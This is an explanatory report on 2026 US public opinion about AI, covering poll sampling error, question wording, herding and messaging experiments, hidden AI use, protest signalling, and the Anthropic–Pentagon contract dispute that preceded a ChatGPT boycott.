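In September 42% were favourable and 51% unfavourable, and in October the figures were 46% and 45%. Net favourability therefore rose 10 points, from −9 to +1. With 1,000 people in each wave, the margin of error for that change is 8.4 points, so the rise is slightly larger than chance usually produces. If opinion had not changed, a swing at least that large in either direction would appear in about one in 50 comparisons.

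That calculation makes polls look more precise than they are, because real samples are not simple random ones. Pollsters weight their results, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population in age, sex, education and so on. Weighting corrects some biases but makes the estimate less stable, since a few heavily weighted people can move it. The design effect measures this loss of precision. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the design effect for the survey of February and March was 1.68, so its 1,330 interviews were worth about as much as 790 from a simple random sample. Similarly, Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points with the design effect included, compared with 2.6 for a simple random sample of the same size.

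If Navigator's waves had Annenberg's design effect, the margin of error for a change would be about 11 points, and chance alone would produce a change of at least 10 points about once in 14 comparisons. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty. Each of the four published shares could be off by up to half a point, so the unrounded change in the samples was somewhere between 8 and 12 points.

The fall from December to September was 17 points, well outside either margin of error. This is strong evidence that opinion worsened over those nine months, but the evidence that it recovered in October is moderate. The net fall from December to October was 7 points, which is within the margin.

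The figures for Republicans and older men look more dramatic but are based on fewer people. In the late-September poll by AP-NORC (2026), 669 of 2,140 respondents were Republicans or leaned that way. A similar share of Navigator's 1,000 respondents would be about 310 people. With samples of that size, the margin for a change in net favourability is about 15 points, and even with 400 Republicans it would be 13. Weighting would raise those margins to between 17 and 20 points, which is more than the 16-point rise among Republicans.

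For a subgroup of 150 people, the margin of error is about 22 points before weighting. Subgroups that small are common in national polls. Annenberg's summer survey, for example, included only 157 independents. If Navigator interviewed about 150 men over 55 in each wave, their 22-point rise is almost equal to the margin of error. If it interviewed 200, the margin would still be 19 points.

Analysts also tend to write about the subgroups that moved most. If a pollster compared 20 separate groups in which nobody had changed their mind, the chance that at least one would show a change beyond its 95% margin of error would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real subgroups overlap, so the figure would differ, but an official who reads that one group has swung by 22 points should ask how many groups the pollster looked at.

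In the table, the October figures for Republicans and older men are within two points of their December figures, which suggests that October's results were not just chance and that September is the outlier. Either both groups viewed AI unusually negatively in September, or Navigator's sample that month happened to include too many of their critics of AI. If the sample was the cause, most of the October "recovery" would come from the change in sample.

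### The president's influence or the passing of bad news

An elite cue is a public position that a politician or other leader takes and followers adopt. Cues should matter most when people have no settled view, and many Republicans had no settled view of the president's record on AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September, 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. 73% of Republicans also said that safety should come before innovation, which left room for a cue to change their opinion. Two weeks later the president publicly took the companies' side, and Republicans' view of AI improved by 16 points.

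Other evidence fits the cue explanation less well. Navigator found that 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about what the president had done, and a cue cannot influence people who missed it. Republicans were also getting mixed signals. Musk, whose net favourability among Republicans was +31 in October, endorsed a slowdown on 12 September and then stood beside the president on the 29th. Amodei can hardly have been a cue for many people, since 83% of respondents did not know who he was.

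Something besides Trump's influence may also have contributed to the rise. If Republicans made up between 31% and 40% of Navigator's sample, their 16-point rise accounts for five or six points of the 10-point national rise. The rest requires an average rise of six or seven points among everyone else, most of whom do not take their opinions from Trump. That rise is too small to distinguish from chance, but Trump's influence alone would not produce it.

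Opinion drifted back in all groups, roughly as it would have if fear had faded with the news, but AI was still in the news in the first days of October. Navigator found that 83% of Americans were hearing about AI, and that 71% of those who actively follow the news were hearing negative stories. About a third of respondents said they heard an equal mix of good and bad. The tone may have become less negative since mid-September, but nobody measured it the same way in the earlier wave.

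Dutch survey data make some form of fading more plausible. Dubèl and colleagues recorded a dip in Dutch views of ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 that had gone by the autumn, without any reassurance from a president. But the dip may have come partly from changes in the panel, and it concerned a single product in its first year, so it is weak evidence of how far Europeans' views of AI companies would swing in 2026.

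The most likely explanation is that opinion improved modestly after a bad September, somewhat more among Republicans because the president had spoken, and that sampling error made the change look larger. Two survey waves are not enough to separate these effects. A pollster could separate them by interviewing the same people again and asking what they had heard about the summit. If the president's remarks mattered, opinion would have shifted more among Republicans who knew about them than among those who did not.

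The October rise, whatever its cause, does not mean that the public was reassured. Quinnipiac's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence: 73% Concerned* (2026), found expectations of harm in daily life almost the same as in March. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll conducted between 9 and 13 October, a week after Navigator's interviews, found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Republicans were about evenly divided, with 51% saying good and 47% bad.

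### How the question and the sample change the answer

A 10-point change between two waves of one survey is small compared with the differences between surveys. In early March 2026, NBC News found that 26% of registered voters had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one (Angelo 2026, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*). In July, the polling firm HarrisX found that 56% of registered voters had a favourable view and 36% an unfavourable one (Barrab 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). Net favourability was 40 points higher in the HarrisX poll.

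Events between March and July are unlikely to explain the gap between the NBC and HarrisX polls, since Annenberg's results did not change over roughly the same months. The answer options explain part of the gap. In the NBC poll, 28% of voters fell into neither camp, compared with 8% in the HarrisX poll, which suggests that NBC's respondents found it easier to avoid taking sides. But even if all of that 28% had chosen the positive camp, the positive share would have reached only 54%. The rest of the gap must come from the question wording or from who took part.

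NBC's own poll shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 34% of the 1,000 voters polled said AI's benefits outweigh its costs, while only 26% of the same voters had a positive view of AI.

Answers also depend on what people have in mind. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 42% said AI was good for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about AI in science and technology, and 45% expected it to make life better for the average person while 35% expected it to make life worse. In the same survey, 70% thought it would have harmful unintended outcomes, so many of the people who expected it to improve life also expected it to cause harm.

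Small changes in wording can also make opinion appear to swing when it hasn't. In April 2025 Quinnipiac asked about AI and "medical advances", and 59% expected more good than harm. In March 2026 it asked about "health care", and only 43% did. Some of that drop may reflect a real loss of confidence in medical AI, but "medical advances" suggests inventing drugs, while "health care" can also include handling insurance claims.

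#### Who is in the sample

Roser's five surveys all used probability (random) samples. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos recruit most of their panel members by mailing randomly selected addresses, then survey them online. People who agree to take part may still differ from those who refuse, but the pollster knows how it selected the people it contacted.

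The Harvard-Harris Poll (2025), which HarrisX helped to run, reports that it recruited volunteers through a range of commercial opt-in web panels and weighted the results by age, sex, region, income, education, party and other traits. If HarrisX recruited the same way for its July poll on AI, that could explain much of the 56%. Weighting can match a panel's share of 60-year-old women to the country's, but it can't show whether the 60-year-old women who sign up to answer questions online like technology more than those who don't.

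The margin of error means less for opt-in panels because it measures chance variation in random samples, and these panels aren't randomly drawn. Narrative Strategies (2026) says of its own poll of 1,033 voters that a traditional margin "does not strictly apply" and gives an approximate margin of 3 points instead. The main danger is that the panel as a whole leans one way, which the margin doesn't measure, so a reader who sees "±3" next to 56% may wrongly think the true figure is almost certainly between 53% and 59%.

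Opt-in polls can still be useful for measuring change. A panel that always overstates support for AI by 15 points will correctly record a 10-point fall, as long as the same kind of people keep answering. But the mix of respondents can change during a sudden reaction. If good news for AI makes its supporters more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, the poll will record a rise although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting for party will not remove that rise if it comes from a change in which Republicans respond.

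Surveys can even differ on which groups are hostile to AI. In Navigator's September poll, 47% of people under 55 viewed AI favourably, compared with 36% of those over 55. Men under 55 were the most favourable group, at 58%. In the October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, the youngest adults were the most negative, with 65% of those under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Gallup also found the young most negative. Both the questions and the way people were recruited may contribute to these differences. An official planning a response to "young people's anger at AI" would do well to check which survey the phrase came from.

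#### Four polls on human extinction

Polls about AI destroying humanity show how these differences can look like a swing in opinion. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument, completed by June 2026, in which 3,008 registered voters were asked whether they thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

| Poll | Answer counted | Dates in 2026 | Share |
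|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | Extinction because of AI is likely | 29 May–3 June | 27% |
| Politico | The risk is moderate, large or almost certain | 13–15 September | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | Published 30 September | 73% |
| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos | There is a high risk of extinction | 9–13 October | 33% |

The polls counted different answers, so their figures do not form a single trend, although they more than double over the summer and then collapse within two weeks. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will end humanity could truthfully say that extinction is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that she is very concerned. The first figure would exclude her and the next two would include her. Fear may have risen in September, but these polls cannot show whether it did.

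What people say they want done about AI also depends on the options a poll offers. The Politico poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, so people who would have preferred to slow down had no option that matched their view. In that poll, 48% agreed with a pause in developing more advanced systems and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A campaigner could cite the 48% as support for a moratorium, and a company could cite the 30% as evidence against one.

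Some findings hold when the wording changes. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A majority that large is unlikely to come from an awkward phrase or a slightly unrepresentative sample, so it is better evidence of what people want than a 10-point movement in any one series.

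### Fear that few people act on

Most people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not treat it as a leading political issue. In Jain's poll, 27% thought extinction likely, but only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% thought AI could end humanity but did not rank it among their top concerns.

The share of people who call AI a priority depends on the question as much as the share who fear it does. In Gallup's open-ended monthly question, no more than 1% named advanced technology in any month from March to September. Navigator lets people choose several priorities for the president and Congress from a list. In September, 16% chose AI, up from 7% the previous December, but 60% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 38% health care. People will call almost any serious-sounding aim important when they don't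 have to choose between it and others, and when AP-NORC asked about AI alone, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

For several reasons, people might expect a catastrophe and still vote on grocery prices. Jain and his colleagues argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Quinnipiac's polls on jobs support this. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people worried that it would make their own job obsolete.

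Voters may also see no candidate who shares their views on AI. In July the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In October Navigator found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or could not say which they trusted, compared with 20% for immigration. A voter who thinks no candidate would do anything about AI would gain little by ranking it first. Some people who tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" may also not fully mean it.

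Jain expects opinion to move quickly once the danger becomes concrete, and he compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that Americans did not want the Supreme Court to overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected a right to abortion, but they did not show how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans until it happened. One analogy cannot establish that AI will follow the same path, and Jain says nobody can know the political effects yet. But the share of workers who fear for their own jobs rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, which is the kind of change that would come first if he is right.

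If he is right, a single accident could push salience from 6% to 30% without changing how dangerous people think AI is.

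## What experiments show about messages, herding and hidden opinions

Navigator's polls could not show why opinion of AI improved in October 2026. Experiments can test causes because researchers decide what each person sees. If they assign people to groups at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from what the groups saw. Researchers can also repeat the same situation several times, which is impossible with real events. But reading five headlines on a screen is not much like living through a scandal.

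### Herding in the laboratory

In the informational cascade model, people ignore their own evidence once enough others have chosen the same way. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested this on groups of six. An urn held either two light balls and one dark one, or two dark and one light, with equal chances. Each person in turn privately saw one ball drawn and then guessed aloud which mix the urn held. Everyone heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier draws. A correct guess earned $2.

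In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses should have outweighed a person's own contrary draw. A cascade formed in 41 of them.

Each draw pointed to the right urn two times in three, so under the model one cascade in five should settle on the wrong urn. When six people name the same urn aloud in turn, their agreement gives an outsider a likelihood ratio of only 4 in favor of that urn, compared with 64 if they had agreed without hearing one another.

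In the other 15 rounds, at least one person departed from the model. A person who follows her own evidence over the crowd's choices may earn less, but everyone after her learns something from her guess, so real crowds probably reveal a little more of what their members know than the model predicts.

Experiments can also use money in place of social approval. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for agreeing with the others. It was meant to reflect proceedings in which people gain by making their reports match everyone else's, and they again observed substantial cascades. That version is close to a reputational cascade, except that participants did not risk losing friends or a job.

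Onlookers seem to know that people sometimes agree with someone popular in public while disagreeing in private. In *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, participants predicted how members of a group who privately preferred a blue design would vote after someone else had backed a yellow one. If that person was popular, participants expected the others to vote for yellow in public but still prefer blue. If that person was anonymous, they expected the others to vote for blue. People who reason this way about a celebrity's campaign against an AI company would give less weight to the fans who repeat its message, which would slow a cascade. But the experiment measured what people expect of others, and they may be less likely to suspect hidden disagreement when they agree with the celebrity.

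These games have a right answer and evidence of known quality, whereas nobody reading an angry post about a chatbot knows how often such posts are right. The games therefore show that people can herd on weak evidence, but not how often real outcries have formed that way.

#### The same history run eight times

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, tested how much luck contributes to a song's success by letting the same songs compete in several separate markets. The researchers invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.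 Every song started with no downloads in each world.

The choices of independent listeners, who saw no counts, gave a measure of each song's quality. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among the independent listeners. Which songs became hits also varied more between worlds than between random subgroups of the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

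In one experiment the website showed the songs and their download counts in a randomly ordered grid, and in another it listed them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The column made success more unequal and harder to predict. Many social media feeds resemble the column, since they put popular posts where more people will see them.

If outrage works in a similar way, the public will seldom ignore the worst AI failures or make a scandal of the most trivial ones, but luck would help decide which of the others cause the biggest scandals. Even when the public picks the right target, the size of the reaction would be an unreliable measure of how serious the failure is, because in the experiment the best songs varied most in their share of downloads. A regulator who ranked failures by the number of complaints would be relying on one of several rankings that could have emerged.

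Songs differ from failures in that a listener can judge a song by hearing it, and no fact could prove the listener wrong. The experiment therefore shows arbitrary results, not mistaken ones. Salganik and colleagues think influence is much stronger in real markets, which have critics and advertising. Participants in their experiment could take part only once and could not talk to one another.

### What messages about AI do to opinion

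Some critics of AI companies argue that stories about human extinction distract people from current harms, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

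They randomly assigned each person to read five headlines, with the opening lines of each story, or to read nothing. The headlines were about extinction, immediate harms or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how great their impact would be.

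The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. The P-value is the chance of an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, which makes it more likely that at least one effect appears by chance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as convincing.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
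|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause extinction-level harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
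| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Reading five headlines raised people's fear of catastrophe by 0.25 points, the same change as if one reader in four had raised their rating by a single point. Their concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. In the June study, people in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and that immediate harms were more likely.

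Only the fall of 0.42 in May fits the critics' worry, and the larger June study did not replicate it. Based on the unadjusted P-value in June, the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. Distraction on the scale seen in May is therefore unlikely, though a small amount is possible.

These ratings may also miss the kind of distraction that matters most to officials. A respondent can rate every risk as high, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. Extinction stories could lead it to choose extinction over biased software, even if no voter had become less worried about bias.

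Hoes and Gilardi asked their questions in the same survey that showed the headlines, and each person took part in only one study, so nobody knows whether the fear lasted a week. In a real swing in public opinion, people see far more than five headlines and talk to friends about them, so the effect could be larger than 0.25 or could disappear as soon as the subject changes.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained activism, and that concern rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for advocacy groups and they aimed to mobilise the public, so they were availability entrepreneurs choosing their examples by experiment. Officials can expect outcries to centre on the harms that move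 people most, which may not be the largest.

#### News of failures

One AI failure can damage the reputation of unrelated AI systems. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung reported 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on governments' use of AI, for example in policing or allocating benefits. People who learned of an AI system's failure generalized it to other AI systems more than people who learned of a human's failure generalized it to other humans. Longoni and colleagues' explanation is that people see AI systems as a group of outsiders who are all much alike.

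That inference is sometimes sound, since two companies may have bought the same model. But people make it without checking, so a wave of hostility towards AI in general after one company's mistake is little evidence that its competitors have the same fault.

Public reactions also depend on the kind of mistake an AI makes. In laboratory experiments, *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that when an AI fails at something humans find easy, people take this as strong evidence that it is bad at everything, although it may do well at harder tasks. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers reduced trust more when they were further from what a person would have expected to hear, although both kinds were equally uninformative about the AI's quality. A screenshot of an absurd answer is therefore likely to cause more outrage than one of a plausible wrong answer,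 even though a parent is more likely to act on the plausible one.

#### Party cues

Researchers could measure the effect of an elite cue by showing everyone the same statement about AI and varying only the politician named as its source. Most of the evidence on parties and AI comes from ordinary surveys, which cannot separate the cue's effect from other influences on opinion.

In the yearly company reputation ranking that Axios publishes with the Harris Poll, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The presidency changed parties in between, but much else changed too. Anthropic's gap was only one point in 2026, although the company had publicly quarrelled with the Trump administration that year. If the president's followers simply adopted his view of each company, Anthropic's gap should have been large.

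*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the Green Party in Germany and the Democrats in the United States were more in favor of AI moderating online content than other voters were. The paper suggests that they were following their leaders, but people may also choose a party because they already agree with it.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reported that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. The statements differed in content as well as speaker, so the ranking cannot show how much the speaker mattered.

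The randomised trial *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* is closer to what an official would need. It ran from August to 1 November 2026, and the researchers have not yet reported results. They asked some participants to think about their economic identity before dividing $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. The trial could show whether this prompt changes what people want done about AI, but it does not test the effect of a politician's endorsement.

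### What people hide about AI

Kuran's theory of preference falsification depends on a gap between what people say and what they think. Researchers have measured such gaps for AI, but mainly about whether people use it.

In *Underreporting of AI use*, Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas asked 338 university students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used it themselves, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Imas adds in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that the students typically thought others used it four to five days a week, while the most common answer about themselves was zero to one day.

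Since the students are one another's peers, the two figures should roughly match. The American broadcaster KQED points out that students may be under-reporting their own use, overestimating other people's, or both. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* reports that when the researchers asked another group of undergraduates to explain the gap, most cited shame and a fear of seeming unable to do the work. That makes under-reporting likely. But students also overestimate how much their peers drink, so the 90% figure may be too high, and the true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

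#### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people admit something without the researcher knowing that they have. One randomly chosen group receives three harmless statements, and each person reports how many are true but not which ones. A second group receives the same three and a sensitive fourth. Because the groups are random, the harmless statements should be true equally often in both. If the first group averages 1.30 and the second 1.44, the sensitive statement must be true for about 14% of people.

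The method fails for anyone to whom all four statements apply, because answering "four" reveals their secret. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to be all true or all false for the same person.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this method with 2,500 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked 504 of the workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. They gave the other 1,996 two lists each, with the sensitive statement in one of them, which gave an estimate of 14.2%. The difference could easily be due to chance, which would suggest that few workers were hiding their AI use.

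Chat records suggest that AI use was more common than the lists indicated. Sehgal and colleagues also collected donated chat histories from 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the histories to the studies those people had completed. They found that 68.4% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. About 63% of the surveyed workers were weekly users too. If they behaved like the donors, at least 43% of everyone surveyed had used AI on a study, three times the estimate from the lists.

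Some workers may have lied even with the protection of a list, which can reduce embarrassment. A list can't help people remember, though, and since ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of the donors' submissions, others may have forgotten using it or may not think of one quick question as help.

The 68.4% may be too high. The donors had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, and another AI model judged which ones ChatGPT had helped with. If that model wrongly flagged one study in 1,000, a donor with 1,750 studies who had never used ChatGPT for a study would still have an 83% chance of being counted as a user. On the other hand, the histories did not cover other chatbots, which many donors also used.

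Judging by the ranges of uncertainty that Sehgal and colleagues report, a list experiment also needs about ten times as many people as a direct question to reach the same precision. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of ways to get honest answers, reports that such techniques sometimes backfire because they confuse people or make the subject seem more sensitive.

#### Which way the concealment runs

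Both students and Prolific workers seem to conceal that they use AI. People who find AI useful may therefore keep quiet during an outcry, making the public sound more hostile than its behaviour suggests. But people who use AI don't necessarily approve of it. Kale describes students who feel they must use AI to keep up, on a campus where peers and professors treat using it as wrong. Such a student could use a chatbot every day and sincerely want the government to restrict it.

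Researchers do not seem to have measured how much people conceal their views on AI companies. The direction of concealment could be reversed among employees whose firms have just adopted AI. A list experiment could test this by including a statement such as "I would be glad if this company went out of business". Running it before any scandal would give officials a baseline for later comparison.

A cheaper measure is to ask people what they think and what share of the country they believe agrees with them. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that AI researchers borrow this method from research on climate change. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports a survey of 6,119 Americans in which 66–80% supported major climate policies, while 80–90% underestimated that support.

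The error is not always in that direction. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, which covers 11 countries, people's estimates of the share of their compatriots who thought climate change was mainly human-caused were 12 points too low in Brazil and 17 points too high in China.

People could be wrong in either direction about what others think of AI. If most Americans wrongly believed that their neighbours liked it, a single well-publicised protest could bring out old complaints, as in Kuran's theory. An outcry would strengthen the mistake if they wrongly believed that their neighbours hated it.

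### Opinion after information and discussion

A deliberative poll tests whether people keep their opinions after hearing information and argument. Organisers question a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and put questions to experts, and then ask the original questions again. Citizens' panels work similarly but usually end with joint recommendations. Anger that persists through this process is better evidence of a settled judgement than anger in an ordinary poll. The judgement can still be mistaken, because the briefing may be slanted and small groups can herd.

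In 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The poll dealt mainly with how chatbots should behave and took place before the hostility of 2025 and 2026, so it cannot show whether that hostility would persist after discussion. Meta also had an interest in the answers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of audience members at a Harvard book talk, taken before and after a presentation on AI and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody restrained its development, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

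People who go to a talk on AI risk are not typical, and this audience was already much more pessimistic than the voters in The Argument's poll. There was no comparison group, and the talk may have influenced people more than the conversation did. The paper interprets the change as a response to information, partly because people who raised their estimates more also tended to become more confident. But an eloquent speaker with a weak argument could produce the same pattern.

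The people who knew least about the subject changed their views the most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI specialists articles on AI safety to read and found a much smaller effect. Their concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. The two groups received different material, so the comparison is loose, but it makes sense that people who have already heard the arguments learn less from hearing them again.

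Officials could apply this to a real swing in opinion by asking respondents how much they knew about AI before the news broke. If opinion has shifted only among people who had hardly thought about AI, it may shift back as easily. A similar shift among people who had followed the subject for years would be better evidence that the news contained something new.

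## Boycotts and protests against AI companies

Cancelling a subscription or protesting outside an office takes money, time or effort, so people who do these things probably care more, or know more, than people who only tell a pollster that they are "very concerned". But some people will protest whatever a company does, so officials have to allow for them before reading a large turnout as a sign that something has gone wrong.

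### Inferring a problem from turnout

Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, describes a political leader who has to choose a policy when the evidence about it is scattered among the public. Protesting is costly, and each person would rather leave it to others. Three kinds of people matter in the model:

- Extremists want one outcome very strongly. Some protest whatever they know, to sway the leader. Others stay at home and hope that an uninformed leader will choose what they want.
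- Apathetic moderates hardly mind which policy wins, so they stay at home even if they know something useful.
- Activist moderates care enough to protest, but only if what they know suggests that the policy should change.

The leader learns only from the turnout of activist moderates. The leader therefore subtracts the estimated number of extremists from the size of the crowd and changes the policy if the remainder is above a threshold.

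Suppose a company changes its chatbot, and an official wants to know whether the change has a serious fault. Twenty committed opponents of the company will protest in any case. Ten activist moderates will protest only if the change has harmed them personally. A serious fault would harm each of the ten with a probability of 60%, and a minor fault with a probability of 20%. If k moderates turn up, the likelihood ratio is:

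likelihood ratio = (0.6 ÷ 0.2)ᵏ × (0.4 ÷ 0.8)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 3ᵏ × 0.5¹⁰⁻ᵏ

Before the protest, the official thinks there is a 10% chance that the fault is serious.

| People in the crowd | Moderates among them | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the fault is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 24 | 4 | 1.3 | 12% |
| 25 | 5 | 7.6 | 46% |
| 26 | 6 | 46 | 84% |

An official should draw a very different conclusion from a crowd of 26 than from a crowd of 23, though the two look much alike. That conclusion depends on the estimated number of committed opponents. If there were actually 22, a crowd of 26 would include only four moderates, and the chance of a serious fault would be 12%.

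The example also assumes that the moderates do not copy one another. Even sincere protest can make a decision worse. *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (Lohmann 1994) models people who protest before a vote to inform the other voters. The vote already pools some of the voters' information, and the protest can add noise to it.

Social media has made it easier to join protests. In *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age*, Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps movements grow quickly but also reveals how many of their members are radicals, whose violence then drives moderates away. Their example is the French Yellow Vests movement of 2018. A protest may therefore shrink because radicals have driven moderates away, even if the moderates still have the same complaint.

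### The dispute behind the ChatGPT boycott

The largest boycott of an AI company so far began with a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions.

On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) defended two exceptions to the military's use of Anthropic's AI. The first was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. The second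 was weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He thought these might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The government said it did not want to do either thing. Toropin and O'Brien (2026), in *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*, quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. He objected to a company dictating the terms of the military's operational decisions and said that unrestricted use would keep Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. A Republican senator and a Democratic senator criticised the Pentagon's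 handling of the dispute.

The two sides therefore disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should be able to stop it. The Pentagon thought the law was enough, but Anthropic also wanted a promise in the contract.

On Friday 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

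In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argued that its contract protected the public better than Anthropic's had. OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract allowed "all lawful purposes", but the models would run only in the cloud, which OpenAI said made it impossible to build them into a fully autonomous weapon. OpenAI would also run its own safety software, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would monitor the work. The company had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer, and it opposed the "supply-chain risk" label.

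Critics replied that the contract relied on existing law, which Amodei had called inadequate. The Daily Upside's *Users Ghost ChatGPT for Claude as OpenAI Strikes Deal with Pentagon* noted that those laws had permitted domestic surveillance in the past.

On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to ban the intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use its models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman conceded that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", although he had meant to calm the dispute.

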